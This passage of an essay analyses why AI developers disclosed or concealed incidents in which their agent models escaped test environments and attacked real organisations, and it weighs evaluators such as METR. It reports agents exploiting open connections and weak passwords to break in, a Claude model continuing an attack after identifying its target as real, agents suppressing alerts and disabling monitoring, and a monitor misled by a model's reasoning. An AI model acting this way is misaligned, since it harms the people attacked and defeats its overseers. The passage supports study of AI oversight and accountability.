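Anthropic's dates support this interpretation. The company says it didn't know about any of the incidents until July 23 or 24. If so, it can't have spent the spring waiting for a competitor to disclose first. Willison (2026) also describes the company as double-checking its logs because of what had happened to OpenAI. Anthropic supplied the dates itself, but it has agreed to let METR question its employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would be a large risk if it had invented the dates. The fourth incident is also easier to explain if the search was real, since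 a company staging a search would be unlikely to admit that it had missed something.

Applying the same test to Meta and Google would require knowing when each company first learned of its incidents. A company that confirmed an incident in August or September could have just found it in a new search, or could have decided to stop hiding an old one.

A competitor's announcement may also make disclosure more attractive to a company that has just found an incident. Suppose disclosing would cost a developer $50 million. If it hid the incident, there would be a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the same $50 million plus a $100 million penalty. Hiding costs $15 million on average (10% of $150 million), so the developer stays silent. Then a competitor discloses something worse. Disclosing now costs the developer only $30 million because it will attract less attention, and the chance of exposure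 rises to 30% because journalists are asking every developer about incidents. Hiding now costs $39 million on average (30% of $130 million), so the developer discloses.

Anthropic may have searched honestly and still found it easier to publish because OpenAI had gone first. The dates show that it didn't wait long to publish, but not whether it would have published the same findings in June. Anthropic used the comparison in its July post, pointing out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while its own had used a connection left open by mistake.

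Anthropic needed only about a day to find incidents that had been in its records since April, which raises the question of why it did not find them sooner. It says it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the fact. The economic models predict that companies will neglect searches with little commercial value, but Anthropic may not have imagined that a test environment would be open to the internet.

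### Whether disclosure is good publicity

Skeptics may object that these disclosures were advertisements. A developer that admits its model broke into a well-defended company also tells customers that the model is very good at hacking. If disclosing benefits the developer, the disclosure cost L could be small or even negative, and the developer would disclose even without any threat of detection.

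Parts of OpenAI's first announcement read like marketing. The company called the incident "unprecedented", referred to state-of-the-art abilities, included a chart of recent models' performance in hacking tests, and encouraged security teams to apply for special access to its models. It also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. In its August post, OpenAI stressed how powerful and persistent its models had become and mentioned a forthcoming model, Astra.

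But a desire for publicity doesn't explain the timing. OpenAI announced its role only after Hugging Face had gone public and the two companies had compared evidence. It called the incident a failure that should never have happened, and it shut down the experimental model that had done most of the damage, so it had no product to sell on the strength of what that model did. It also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as significant cost. That money went on fixing the problem, so it isn't strictly a cost of disclosure, but OpenAI could have bought publicity for less.

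The Claude incidents would have been poor advertisements for the models' hacking ability. Anthropic wrote that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Willison found the incidents less impressive than OpenAI's. Anthropic had more to gain from appearing candid than from showing off their skill. It emphasized that it had found the incidents by searching for them, that the victims hadn't noticed, and that its newest model had stopped after it identified its target as real. In September, Anthropic reported that the model usually continued the attack when it reran the situation, which undermined the last of those points. A company interested only in its image would probably have left that result out.

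Being open about an incident can also prolong the bad press. Platformer noted that giving outside researchers access brought the incident back into the news a month later. A developer watching this might conclude that a short statement in July would have been safer.

The advertising theory is hardest to rule out as an explanation of which incidents developers publish. A company might announce impressive incidents and keep quiet about embarrassing or tedious ones. OpenAI's silence about the German forum fits this theory, since Mowshowitz concedes that the agents there showed no abilities beyond those in the later incidents. But it would fit equally well if OpenAI disclosed only what others were likely to find. A list of all 80 incidents, with dates and severity, would help decide between the two explanations.

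### California's lawsuit

Any gain from publicity must be weighed against the legal consequences. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI about the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served the company with a subpoena on September 30, and sued it on November 16.

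In the lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation, and could range from $400,000 if it counted only the 80 incidents to $5 billion if it counted each of a million customers who had relied on a misleading statement.

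Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint cites the company's report in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. It also cites research that OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. (The October report may not have been entirely spontaneous, because OpenAI had received the subpoena only days before and could expect investigators to ask about such problems.)

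California is also suing OpenAI over alleged concealment. The complaint says the company misled the public about its safety practices, and the gap between 80 incidents and 27 supports that claim. If OpenAI loses, the effect on other developers will depend on the court's reasoning. A ruling based mainly on the gap will increase the penalty for concealment and encourage them to disclose more, but one based mainly on the break-in and OpenAI's own published research will make disclosure riskier.

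OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The complaint names no other developer, although Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents by then. In the car recall data, too, the first firm to announce suffers most. But OpenAI's incident was larger, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, is accused of keeping dozens of other incidents quiet, so the order of the announcements may have had little to do with why the complaint names only OpenAI.

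The lawsuit also doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to come forward in July. If OpenAI had said nothing and Hugging Face had then traced the attack to OpenAI's server, California would probably have sued anyway, with a much stronger claim of deception.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since let outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer periods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a set range of work.

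Such evaluators can raise the probability of detecting incidents in tests that no customer or victim can see, where it is lowest. If an internal incident has a 5% chance of coming to light by other means, disclosure is worthwhile only if the concealment penalty exceeds 19 times the disclosure cost. If evaluators also have a 30% chance of finding the incident, and half of what they find reaches the public, the overall chance of exposure rises to about 19%, and the penalty has to be only about four times the disclosure cost.

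The prospect of outside review can also make a company look harder for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR began its investigation. Developers may record events more carefully if they expect outsiders to read the records, although some might write less down.

How much the public learns from outside evaluators depends on their agreements with developers. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays. A delay of a few months would matter a lot to an investor deciding whether to buy shares next week.

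In METR's August investigation, for example, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement helps readers tell a complete account from a censored one. If a later report left it out, readers would have reason to suspect that something important had been removed.

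METR didn't accept payment, but it needs good relationships with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting evaluators in future. It wrote that this concern had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that stays inside a company for years will probably feel this pressure more strongly than one that visits for six days.

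The number of transcripts is another obstacle. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need more than 2,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched. Evaluators therefore have to use AI models for most of the reading, and METR said the agents it used for this were often unreliable. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the incident with the malicious software, because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

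Finally, evaluators can report only on what a company lets them examine, so even a thorough and honest investigation can leave out an earlier incident if the company chooses the dates. OpenAI limited METR's August investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. That excluded the warning signs in May and the company's handling of the alerts, and Mowshowitz complains that it also excluded the German forum.
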